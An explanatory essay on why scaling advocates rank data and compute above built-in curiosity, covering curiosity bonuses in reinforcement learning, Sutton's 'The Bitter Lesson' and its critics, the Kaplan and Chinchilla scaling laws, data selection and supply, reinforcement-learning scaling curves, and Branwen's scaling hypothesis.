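# Why scaling advocates put data and compute before built-in curiosity

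## Built-in curiosity and Sutton's case against building things in

In artificial intelligence (AI), built-in curiosity is a drive to explore that engineers add to a learning system alongside its assigned task. The idea comes from psychology. Children explore the world long before anyone rewards them for it, and some researchers think a general learning machine will need a similar drive. Scaling advocates instead hold that simple learning methods, given enough data and computing power ("compute"), make such a drive unnecessary or produce its benefits along the way. Much of their case against building things in goes back to computer scientist Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), though Sutton has not always agreed with them.

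### Sparse reward and the curiosity bonus

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score called reward. Training then makes actions that led to a high score more probable and actions that led to a low score less probable. The system has to find some reward before it can learn from it, so it must explore, which means trying actions whose results are still unknown in order to find better ones. Many systems begin by acting more or less at random. This works when reward is frequent, as in many video games, but fails when reward is sparse, meaning so rare that random actions almost never earn it. Every attempt then scores zero, so the system has no basis for favoring some actions over others.

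Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested their system in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was one point for finding a vest. Even a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built their own nine-room maze and trained a system on the goal reward alone. It never reached the goal in any trial. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a more famous obstacle, a randomly acting player picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million, according to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*.

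The curiosity remedy pays the system for exploring as such. Designers add a second term to the reward:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

Intrinsic reward is extra reward that the designer adds for novelty, surprise or learning, and the weight β sets how much it counts relative to the task reward. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues added it to five Atari games with sparse reward, using a weight of 1 on the task and 0.01 on curiosity. Scores improved in four of the five games without any tuning. In their maze, the system always failed without intrinsic reward and typically reached the goal every time with it.

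The intrinsic term is often the error of the system's own predictions. In the version by Pathak and colleagues, one network condenses each screen into a list of 288 numbers, its features. A second network takes the present features and the chosen action and predicts the features of the next screen. When the next screen arrives, the reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the fact:

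intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Here η is a scaling constant. The predictions are bad in unfamiliar places, so the reward there is high. As the predictor trains on those places, the error shrinks, and the system gets more reward by going somewhere else.

A good deal of engineering goes into deciding what should count as surprising. Leaves moving in a breeze are always unpredictable and have no bearing on the task, so a system rewarded for mispredicting raw pixels could stay in front of them indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues addressed this by training the feature network on a side task, predicting which action the system had taken between two successive screens. Leaves do not help with that prediction, so training does not push the features to represent them. This only partly solves the problem. When Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze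 and gave the system an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically because the random pictures kept producing prediction errors.

Their random-network method replaces the forecast of the next screen with a prediction that chance can't affect. A network with random, frozen settings turns each screen into numbers, always the same ones for the same screen, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network's errors are large on unfamiliar screens. With these errors as a bonus, Burda and colleagues report, the system averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 without it and 4,753 for an average human player. On Pitfall!, another game with very sparse reward, neither version found any positive reward. The system also could not make long plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player must pass up easy doors and save two keys for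 the last ones, which the system only rarely happened to do.

### Next-token prediction and the scaling advocates

Scaling advocates start from pretraining, where the problem of finding reward does not come up. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage in making a modern language model, and it usually consists of next-token prediction on a very large body of human text. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and training adjusts the model's settings so that the token that did follow gets a higher probability next time. Every token in the text supplies a correction, so the training signal is dense. The model's predictions also don't affect what text it sees, which is why pretraining needs no exploration. Sutton complained about this lack of influence in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with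 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

Sean Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, calls the anonymous blogger Gwern Branwen the earliest person outside OpenAI to anticipate the potential of large language models. In a passage that the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen quotes, Branwen described OpenAI as betting heavily, as a start-up would, on a "scaling hypothesis". The bet was that simple reinforcement learning algorithms, running on large and simple networks, would "meta-learn their way to powerful capabilities", which would bring in money for still more compute. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, so that the trained network can pick up a new task from a few examples or trials. If that is possible, a large network might also learn a good way of exploring, and nobody would need to design one.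 This ambitious form of the scaling position goes well beyond Sutton's essay.

### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and shared in the 2024 Turing Award for that work. The essay, dated 13 March 2019, opens with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Sutton argues that most researchers work as if their compute were fixed, in which case adding human expertise is one of the only ways to improve a system. That assumption fails over any period slightly longer than a research project. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton used a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, compute grows fourfold over a three-year project and about 100-fold over ten years, so methods that can use the added compute will overtake those that can't.

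Sutton supports his case with the histories of four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, methods with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used more computation. Deep learning has since relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation. Computer vision began with hand-designed features such as edges and "generalized cylinders". Modern networks have discarded these and keep only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few kinds of invariance.

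Sutton sees the same pattern in these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying, but in the long run the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning, the two methods that in his view "seem to scale arbitrarily". A chess program that searches can examine more continuations when it gets more processors, and a network that learns can train on more games, without anyone having to come up with a new idea for each increase.

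Sutton argues that knowledge and computation conflict in practice, though not necessarily in principle. Time spent on one leaves less for the other, researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system until general methods no longer fit it well.

The chess example is weaker than the essay makes it look. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second, but Nielsen points out that it judged them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. Some came from expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. Its builders said that one of these, a rule about when a pawn only half blocks a rook, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue therefore combined fast search with human knowledge of chess. Nielsen grants that AlphaZero, which DeepMind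 gave only the rules and which learned by playing itself, is the kind of example Sutton needs. He still objects to Sutton's word "ultimately" because it doesn't specify when. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

This is consistent with Sutton's pattern, the second part of which is that built-in knowledge helps for a while. Nielsen's correction therefore undermines an illustration but not the long-run claim. It does mean that the essay can't be used to predict when built-in knowledge will stop helping. Sutton conceded something similar when he told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years. A curiosity bonus could be the best tool available at one level of compute and a hindrance at a thousand times more, and a researcher can't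 tell from the essay which situation she is in.

In *A Better Lesson*, a reply written within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that human ingenuity had moved to a different place and that Sutton had not counted it. Engineers design convolution into a network so that it does not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and other people assemble and label the training images. Sutton's later restatement partly answers the objection. "You need fancy algorithms," he told Sequoia Capital, so long as they scale with computation. That shifts the question from whether a human designed a component to how the component behaves as compute grows, and this form of the lesson is the most useful for thinking about curiosity.

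### Whether the lesson counts against curiosity

The word "curiosity" does not occur in the essay, and two readings of it lead to opposite answers.

An opponent of built-in curiosity can quote Sutton's warning against "building in how we think we think". Researchers noticed that children explore, named the trait, and wrote a formula for it. Pathak and colleagues introduce their method with a three-year-old entertaining herself on a playground. They then had to decide that the system should attend to things it can control or that can affect it, and ignore others, such as leaves. That looks very much like a human theory of the mind, and the theory may also be a poor one. Intrinsic reward is the approach researchers most commonly associate with machine curiosity, but it aligns poorly with biological curiosity, according to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines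 Should Have* (2022). Sutton also tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about the contents of minds", and a squared prediction error is a very simple way to think about curiosity.

The passage just after that warning supports the case for built-in curiosity. Sutton's examples of contents that should not be built in are space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He says these belong to the outside world and are endlessly complex. He wants designers to build in only the "meta-methods that can find and capture" that complexity, so that systems "can discover like we can". A curiosity bonus contains no facts about mazes or Atari games but is a procedure for getting them, so it seems to belong with search and learning.

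The experiments mostly favour treating curiosity as a general method. Burda and colleagues ran the same basic method in 54 environments with no task reward. In about 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the features, the curious system scored higher than a random player. Features from an untrained random network did nearly as well as learned ones in training, so the method does not seem to depend heavily on human insight into what matters in a game. Learned features did, however, transfer better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. The method also improved with scale. When the team raised the number of game copies running in parallel from 128 to 2,048, the system got much further in Mario and discovered 11 levels. However, curiosity did worse than random play in a few games, and the team suspects that it did well in others partly because game designers lay out levels to reward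 curious players.

Montezuma's Revenge allows a more direct check, because results exist both with and without the bonus. By 2018 several groups could reliably reach about 2,500 points with no special exploration method, but they got no further, even though some used very large amounts of simulated play. With the random-network bonus, Burda and colleagues reached 7,570 points using 32 parallel copies of the game and 10,070 using 1,024. The larger runs processed about ten times as many frames, so scale helped only modestly. For reinforcement learning from scratch on this game, a simple built-in drive plus scale did better than scale alone. That result does not apply to systems that start from human text, on which scaling advocates now base their case.

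Sutton's own record also suggests that he would not rule out building in curiosity. In 1990 he introduced Dyna-Q+, a learning program that adds a bonus for actions it has not tried lately. *Dyna-Q+*, a course chapter on the method, says that it "rewards curiosity". Mahmood (2020), in the lecture slides *Planning, Learning and Acting*, describes the bonus as growing with the number of steps since the last try. In the standard notation it is κ√τ, where τ is that number and κ is a small constant. The purpose was practical, because a system that never revisits old options will not find a new short cut when a maze changes.

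Thirty-five years later, Patel asked Sutton what the reward function of a general learning system should be. Sutton answered that reward is arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it is perhaps nuts, and for animals generally it is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He added that there should also be a component for "your increasing understanding of your environment", which he said "would be sort of an intrinsic motivation." This was one hedged remark in a long conversation, and he did not develop it, but it makes a drive to understand part of the reward itself, as the builders of curious machines do.

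The wording also matters because reward for *increasing* understanding is different from reward for surprise. Television static surprises the system forever but teaches it nothing, so a reward based on improvement would give it nothing for watching. Researchers have known of this alternative since the early 1990s, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later Burda and colleagues still found such methods hard to scale. By the standard of "The Bitter Lesson", that was a serious weakness, at least in 2018, in the version of curiosity that Sutton seems to prefer.

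Sutton's essay offers a test for any method, which is whether it keeps helping as compute grows. Simple curiosity bonuses passed that test modestly, so the essay alone gives scaling advocates no argument against them. To conclude that nobody needs such a bonus, advocates must also claim that some other scalable method makes it redundant, and the method they propose is the language model.

### Do language models obey the lesson?

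Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify scaling up language models, as the one known way to use huge amounts of compute to learn about the world. Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the losing approach in the pattern he describes. He also rejects the idea that a pretrained model is a useful starting point for such learning.

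Sutton argues that next-token prediction lacks both a goal and a ground truth. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting text as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. He sees no ground truth because training shows the model what a person wrote next, but not whether that was the right thing to write. In reinforcement learning, the right action is by definition the one that brings reward, so a system can check its beliefs against results. Patel objected that next-token prediction does involve predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, what it ought to say, rather than the world's response.

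These points count against pretraining more than against the systems companies now build with it, because developers also train pretrained models by reinforcement learning. Patel cited the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said mathematics was closer to planning with known rules, while the consequences of acting in the physical world "have to be learned". If reward supplies a goal, a language model trained on reward has one, and the remaining dispute is over how far such training extends beyond fields where a computer can check the answer.

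By 2026 Sutton's verdict had become more balanced. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are "both a positive example and a negative example of the bitter lesson". In his view, training on the internet allowed enormous scaling, but the internet is finite and the world is "massively bigger than everything we've stored" there, so relying on human knowledge eventually holds the system back. He called the models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he put at 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence. He also complained that their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, never change once people start using them. His colleague Khurram Javed acknowledged exceptions in the same conversation, such as a code-completion model that its maker updates from users' data. The two men have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually from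 experience, so they have a commercial as well as a scientific interest in these criticisms of language models.

Much of the disagreement is about whose knowledge counts, a question Anna Rogers (2026) raises about Sutton's essay in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. Sutton's four histories are about knowledge that researchers put in by hand. A language model contains little of that and much more of what other people have written down. A chess or Go program can generate new games with computation alone, but somebody has to write a text, and Rogers argues that synthetic text can teach a model new formats without supplying new facts. Scaling advocates who count only the researchers' knowledge can fairly call the language model a success for the lesson. Sutton also counts the writers' knowledge, and infers that relying on it limits how far the model can go. If he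 is right, a system that has exhausted its text must get its next data by acting, and it will again have to find reward before it can learn from it.

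## What the scaling laws measure and what they leave out

Scaling advocates base their expectation that language models will keep improving on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Loss measures prediction error, which training reduces. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a text. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 per cent.

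### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When neither of the other two quantities was holding the model back, loss followed a power law in each:

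loss ∝ N^−0.076 (parameters)

loss ∝ D^−0.095 (tokens of data)

loss ∝ C^−0.050 (compute, spent in the best way)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. A loss of 3 falls to 2.67, and the typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 5 to 7 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These gains are small, but they followed the same pattern over eight orders of magnitude in compute. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers.

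"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use less than twice as much data. The paper suggests that "big models may be more important than big data."

### Chinchilla and the corrected balance

Two years later a team at DeepMind reversed that advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Three different methods of analysis agreed that data should grow roughly in step with model size. One of the methods fitted this formula:

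L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what a person will write next is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, was large and had seen relatively little text. The team spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the data. Putting both into the formula gives these losses, rounded to three decimals:

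| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Shrinking the model raises the predicted loss by 0.031, and the extra text lowers it by 0.088. The real Chinchilla also beat Gopher, scoring 67.6 per cent against 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The team acknowledged that they had no other pair of runs to compare at that scale.

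Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the disagreement with Kaplan. Kaplan's team had trained all their models with the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule (which reduces the step size during training), so losses measured partway through a run were higher than a run scheduled to end at that point would have reached. Most of their models were also very small. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) gave a simpler explanation, that Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small network. When Pearce and Song simulated small models from Hoffmann's formula and counted parameters Kaplan's way, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's. Their simulation didn't involve the learning rate, so the schedule may have mattered less than Hoffmann's team thought. In *Resolving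 Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) came close to Kaplan's law with real training runs by copying the original batch size, schedule and counting method.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in Hoffmann's formula too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Hoffmann's paper had also rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions, and reported error margins so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new fit implies about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods.

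The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They predict a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still better, but by less than half the original margin. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have done worse than Chinchilla, but with the corrected ones it would have done better. Fine-grained conclusions from the formula are therefore less reliable than the general advice to grow data and model size together, which has held up and which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms under a range of changes to the analysis.

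### A formula with no term for curiosity

A company can buy parameters, tokens and compute, and loss falls predictably as it buys more. Branwen, among others, extrapolated the curves far beyond the models that Kaplan's team had trained. The formulas have no term for the learner's motivation, so an advocate can infer that progress doesn't depend on it.

The lack of a curiosity term in the scaling laws is weak evidence that curiosity doesn't matter, because a fitted formula contains only quantities that the experimenters varied. Every model in both studies was trained to predict the next token in text that people had gathered. None had a curiosity bonus or any control over what it read next, so the experiments can't show whether either would have helped. Kaplan's team also trained LSTMs, an older type of network, on the same text, and these matched Transformers on the early tokens of a passage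 but not on the later ones. The type of network therefore matters, even though the formula has no term for it, and its effect is included in the fitted constants. If curiosity improved learning, it could show up in the same way, as a better constant or a steeper exponent.

Loss is also not the same as general ability. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks. Chinchilla's results are mostly encouraging, since it beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Loss on web text doesn't measure how well a system acts in an unfamiliar place, where the bonuses of Pathak, Burda and their colleagues helped.

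Kaplan's team trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only links with at least three points from other users, which they treated as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The data in these experiments had therefore already been filtered by what interested Reddit's users. The text may also explain the scaling curves. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the data law to two statistical properties of natural language. If that is right, a system that gathered its own data by acting might face quite different exponents. For a similar reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a scaling law is a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

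### Choosing what to learn from

Under a power law, each new example improves the model less than the one before, because much of a large dataset repeats what the model has already learned. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether choosing the examples could avoid this. They worked out the theory for a perceptron, a minimal network that separates two classes with a straight boundary. They briefly trained a probe network, ranked the examples by how close they lay to its boundary, and trained a new network on only the closest, which are the hardest. Error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples when they are random, but it can fall exponentially when they are well chosen, provided that the fraction kept shrinks as the original pool grows. When the pool is small, keeping the easy examples works better.

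Image classifiers showed the same pattern on three datasets. The gains were modest on ImageNet, the hardest of the three, where the best rankings let the team discard about 20 per cent of the images without losing accuracy. The team did not test language models.

One of their rankings scores each image by the average error that about ten briefly trained networks make on it. This is very nearly the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues, applied to a set of images instead of a maze. It has a similar weakness, because an example can be hard for the probe, the model used to score it, without being informative. If the probe's decision boundary is 20 degrees off the true one, the theory predicts no lasting gain from keeping less than 46 per cent of the data.

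Later work has narrowed the claim. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking methods of this kind are generally unsuited to keeping 30 per cent of the data or less, where most do worse than random selection. The largest gains had been expected in that range. The theory has held up better. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which a small curated dataset beats the full one, and confirms the predictions on ImageNet. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that a slightly modified version of keeping the hard examples is optimal when data is plentiful, and that keeping the easy ones is optimal when it is scarce.

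For language models, the benefit of selecting training data seems to shrink as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web text by its match to the target tasks and finds that the best share to keep rises with compute. Its fitted formula gives 4 per cent as the best share at 10^20 operations and 40 per cent at 10^24, which is slightly more compute than was used to train Gopher. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared five standard filters with no filter, on a sample of 670 million tokens from the web archive Common Crawl. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with unfiltered text after enough passes over the data. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved the larger models, perhaps because words such as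 "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues see this as another case of Sutton's pattern, as their title suggests. They extrapolate that the crossover for a full 240-trillion-token archive would come at about 10^30 operations, well over a million times the compute used to train Gopher, so filters may be useful for a long time. The result also concerns fixed filters, which don't depend on what the model already knows, whereas a curious learner's choices would change as it learned.

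In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) regard picking examples from a fixed dataset, or trying new actions in a fixed simulator, as a limited form of exploration, because it changes only the order and frequency of what the system sees. They consider it more important to look for data that the dataset doesn't contain, which they call active collection. Their example is a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon and so returns there more often. It collects more data about Amazon's pages, gets better at using them, and ends up never visiting the sites where prices are lower. Training longer on the same data wouldn't help, because that data doesn't include the lower prices.

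Mohri's result doesn't affect this argument, since every filter in that study worked on text that someone had already collected. But the argument doesn't show that models need built-in curiosity either. Jiang and colleagues allow people to guide the search for new data, so a company that notices its model is bad at song lyrics and sends a web crawler to fetch some is doing a version of what they recommend. They argue that somebody has to explore, and so far people have done that for pretraining.

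### The supply of text

Hoffmann's law makes data as important as model size, but companies can't buy text that hasn't been written. His team projects that a model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate the usable stock of public human text at around 400 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. In the 2024 version of their forecast, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the limit in about four years. The forecast's median date is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading advocate of scaling, has since stressed this limit.

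Developers can stretch the supply of training text. Heavy filtering leaves only about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens, so training large models on the rest, which Mohri found they can use, would help a great deal. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies the case where compute is plentiful and text is not, including combining several models and then condensing them into one. Villalobos and colleagues also mention synthetic text and data from other fields.

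The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that with 400 trillion tokens, the data penalty would be only about 0.01, so more text of the same kind could hardly reduce the loss further. This figure is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates some 800 times beyond the largest training set in the fit, and small changes in loss can mean large changes in ability. Still, if a model trained on nearly everything people have written lacked some ability, more such text would probably not help. The model would need either a better way of learning from the text or another kind of data, which developers now get mainly through reinforcement learning.

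### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

In 2022 Jiang and colleagues could find no evidence that reinforcement learning improved on new tasks along a power law, as pretraining did. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supplied something comparable for language models. They spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on training runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check. The share of held-out problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

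R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

The ceiling depends on the method. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss formula also raised it substantially. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Design therefore matters more here than Kaplan's results on network shape suggest, and extra compute can't make up for a low ceiling. A larger model also helps. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the biggest model in the study overtook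 the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

It is still unclear how far the S-curve can be trusted. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at more compute than most compute budgets allow, and that the data also fit a simpler law well, with the score rising with the logarithm of compute. Both laws extrapolate reliably to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning. The pretraining laws extrapolate much further.

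Khatri and colleagues offer some support for the view that a learner's choices matter little. Changing the curriculum, meaning which problems the model practices on and when, mostly changed how fast the model approached its performance ceiling and had little effect on the ceiling itself. But they state that their formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. More compute meant more passes over the same set of about 53,000 problems. The model could not look for new ones, and the design choices they compared did not include a bonus for novelty.

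The old difficulty with sparse reward also remains. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average of the 16. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The final recipe drops such problems from the batch, along with those the model always solves. This sensibly saves compute, but the model can't learn from the hardest problems until a later attempt succeeds.

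## The claim that predicting text is enough

Developers can use the scaling laws to predict a model's loss, but not what a model with that loss will be able to do. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues for a link between the two. He wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet the model could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen took this as a sign that large-scale training produces abilities nobody designed, and exploration might be one of them.

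### From letter frequencies to understanding

What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, history and what other people want. A model that learns these things will predict text better. Models learn the easy patterns first because they help with almost every sentence. Correcting the remaining errors requires facts, reasoning or a grasp of people's motives.

Branwen describes this process in bits per character. A loss of one bit means that the model is as uncertain about the next character as about a coin toss. His figures are only illustrations, based on his observations of small networks that predict one character at a time.

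| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter and the space are |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how to spell and punctuate them |
| Just under 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences |

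As a model learns harder things, its predictions improve by smaller amounts. In Branwen's example, Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but a model that chooses between the two at random adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. (Branwen puts it at just under 0.02.) Subtler errors, such as calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

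People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits lower than the model in Branwen's illustration. He attributes that gap to everything the model still gets wrong, from whether ice cream melts in a freezer to how a dozen dinner guests scheme for power. He argues that closing the gap completely would take "nothing less than true understanding."

A model could also lower its loss by memorizing, but Branwen argues that this stops being the best strategy once there is enough data. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method of addition takes up, so it memorizes a small dataset. An internet-sized dataset contains far more sums than the network can store, and the general method becomes the most compact way to predict them all. He explains meta-learning in the same way. When each stretch of text poses a slightly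 different task, a general procedure for working out the task works better than a separate procedure for each one.

### Branwen's doubts, and a mixed-up unit

Branwen calls the argument "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him. It felt like a magic trick, and it reminded him of algorithms that can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. He worried that sentences demanding reasoning might be so rare that a model would need more text than exists. The model might also have to be impossibly large, need a different architecture to handle abstraction, or go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He set these doubts aside because GPT-3 worked, though he hadn't answered each of them. He knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

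His evidence therefore depends on how much GPT-3 improved, and he seems to have mixed up his units. He writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss per token, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. The first figure is in bits. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32. The second comes from a scaling formula like those of Kaplan's team, which give loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is apparently about 25 per cent.

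Other figures in Branwen's notes show uneven improvement. On Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of English text, perplexity fell from 35.7 to 20.5, which reduces the loss by 16 per cent. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from all the words before it, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0, which halves the loss. The larger model gained more where prediction depends on distant context, as Branwen's argument implies it would, though two tests are weak evidence.

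GPT-3 was still far from ideal prediction. Branwen estimates that a model would need about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to predict text as well as people do, though he calls this extrapolation irresponsible. Even if ideal prediction requires understanding, little follows about the models companies can build. Those models can reduce their loss slightly in many ways, and only experiments can show which abilities they gain by doing so.

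### Exploration as a by-product

Branwen distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. The strong one, OpenAI's bet, is that sophisticated behavior emerges in a large enough network because it is the easiest way to handle all the tasks and data. He attributes the weak one to DeepMind, which in his account was replicating a mammal's brain module by module. Each module could scale, but researchers still had to invent it. He lists exploration among the basic problems that every organism solves, along with long-term memory and linking rewards to actions. His example of DeepMind's approach is Agent57, an Atari-playing system whose many parts include a purpose-built exploration mechanism. He describes such systems as combining everything available to see what works.

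If the strong hypothesis is right, a model doesn't need a separate module for exploration. Branwen's most useful example is Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand. OpenAI trained its network on millions of random variations of a simulated world. In each new run, Branwen writes, the network "probes its environment" and stores in its short-term memory what it learns about controlling the hand.

If friction and weight were always the same during training, the network could learn one fixed routine. When they differ from run to run, no fixed routine works well, and a network that first tests how things respond will earn more reward. Training then strengthens the testing even if the designers add no bonus for it. The variety has to be large, though. Branwen notes that in the game CoinRun, systems trained on hundreds of levels got worse at levels they had not seen, and began to generalize only when trained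 on thousands.

Branwen also quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, who said of meta-learning that "you can't avoid this happening," provided that the system has a memory, reinforcement learning shapes how it uses that memory, and its tasks are related. Pretraining on text does not meet the reinforcement learning condition. Probing could help Dactyl because its movements changed what happened to it next. A language model in pretraining can't influence what comes next, so it gains nothing by probing. It can still learn how people explore from what they write about their searches, experiments and mistakes, and it may imitate them later.

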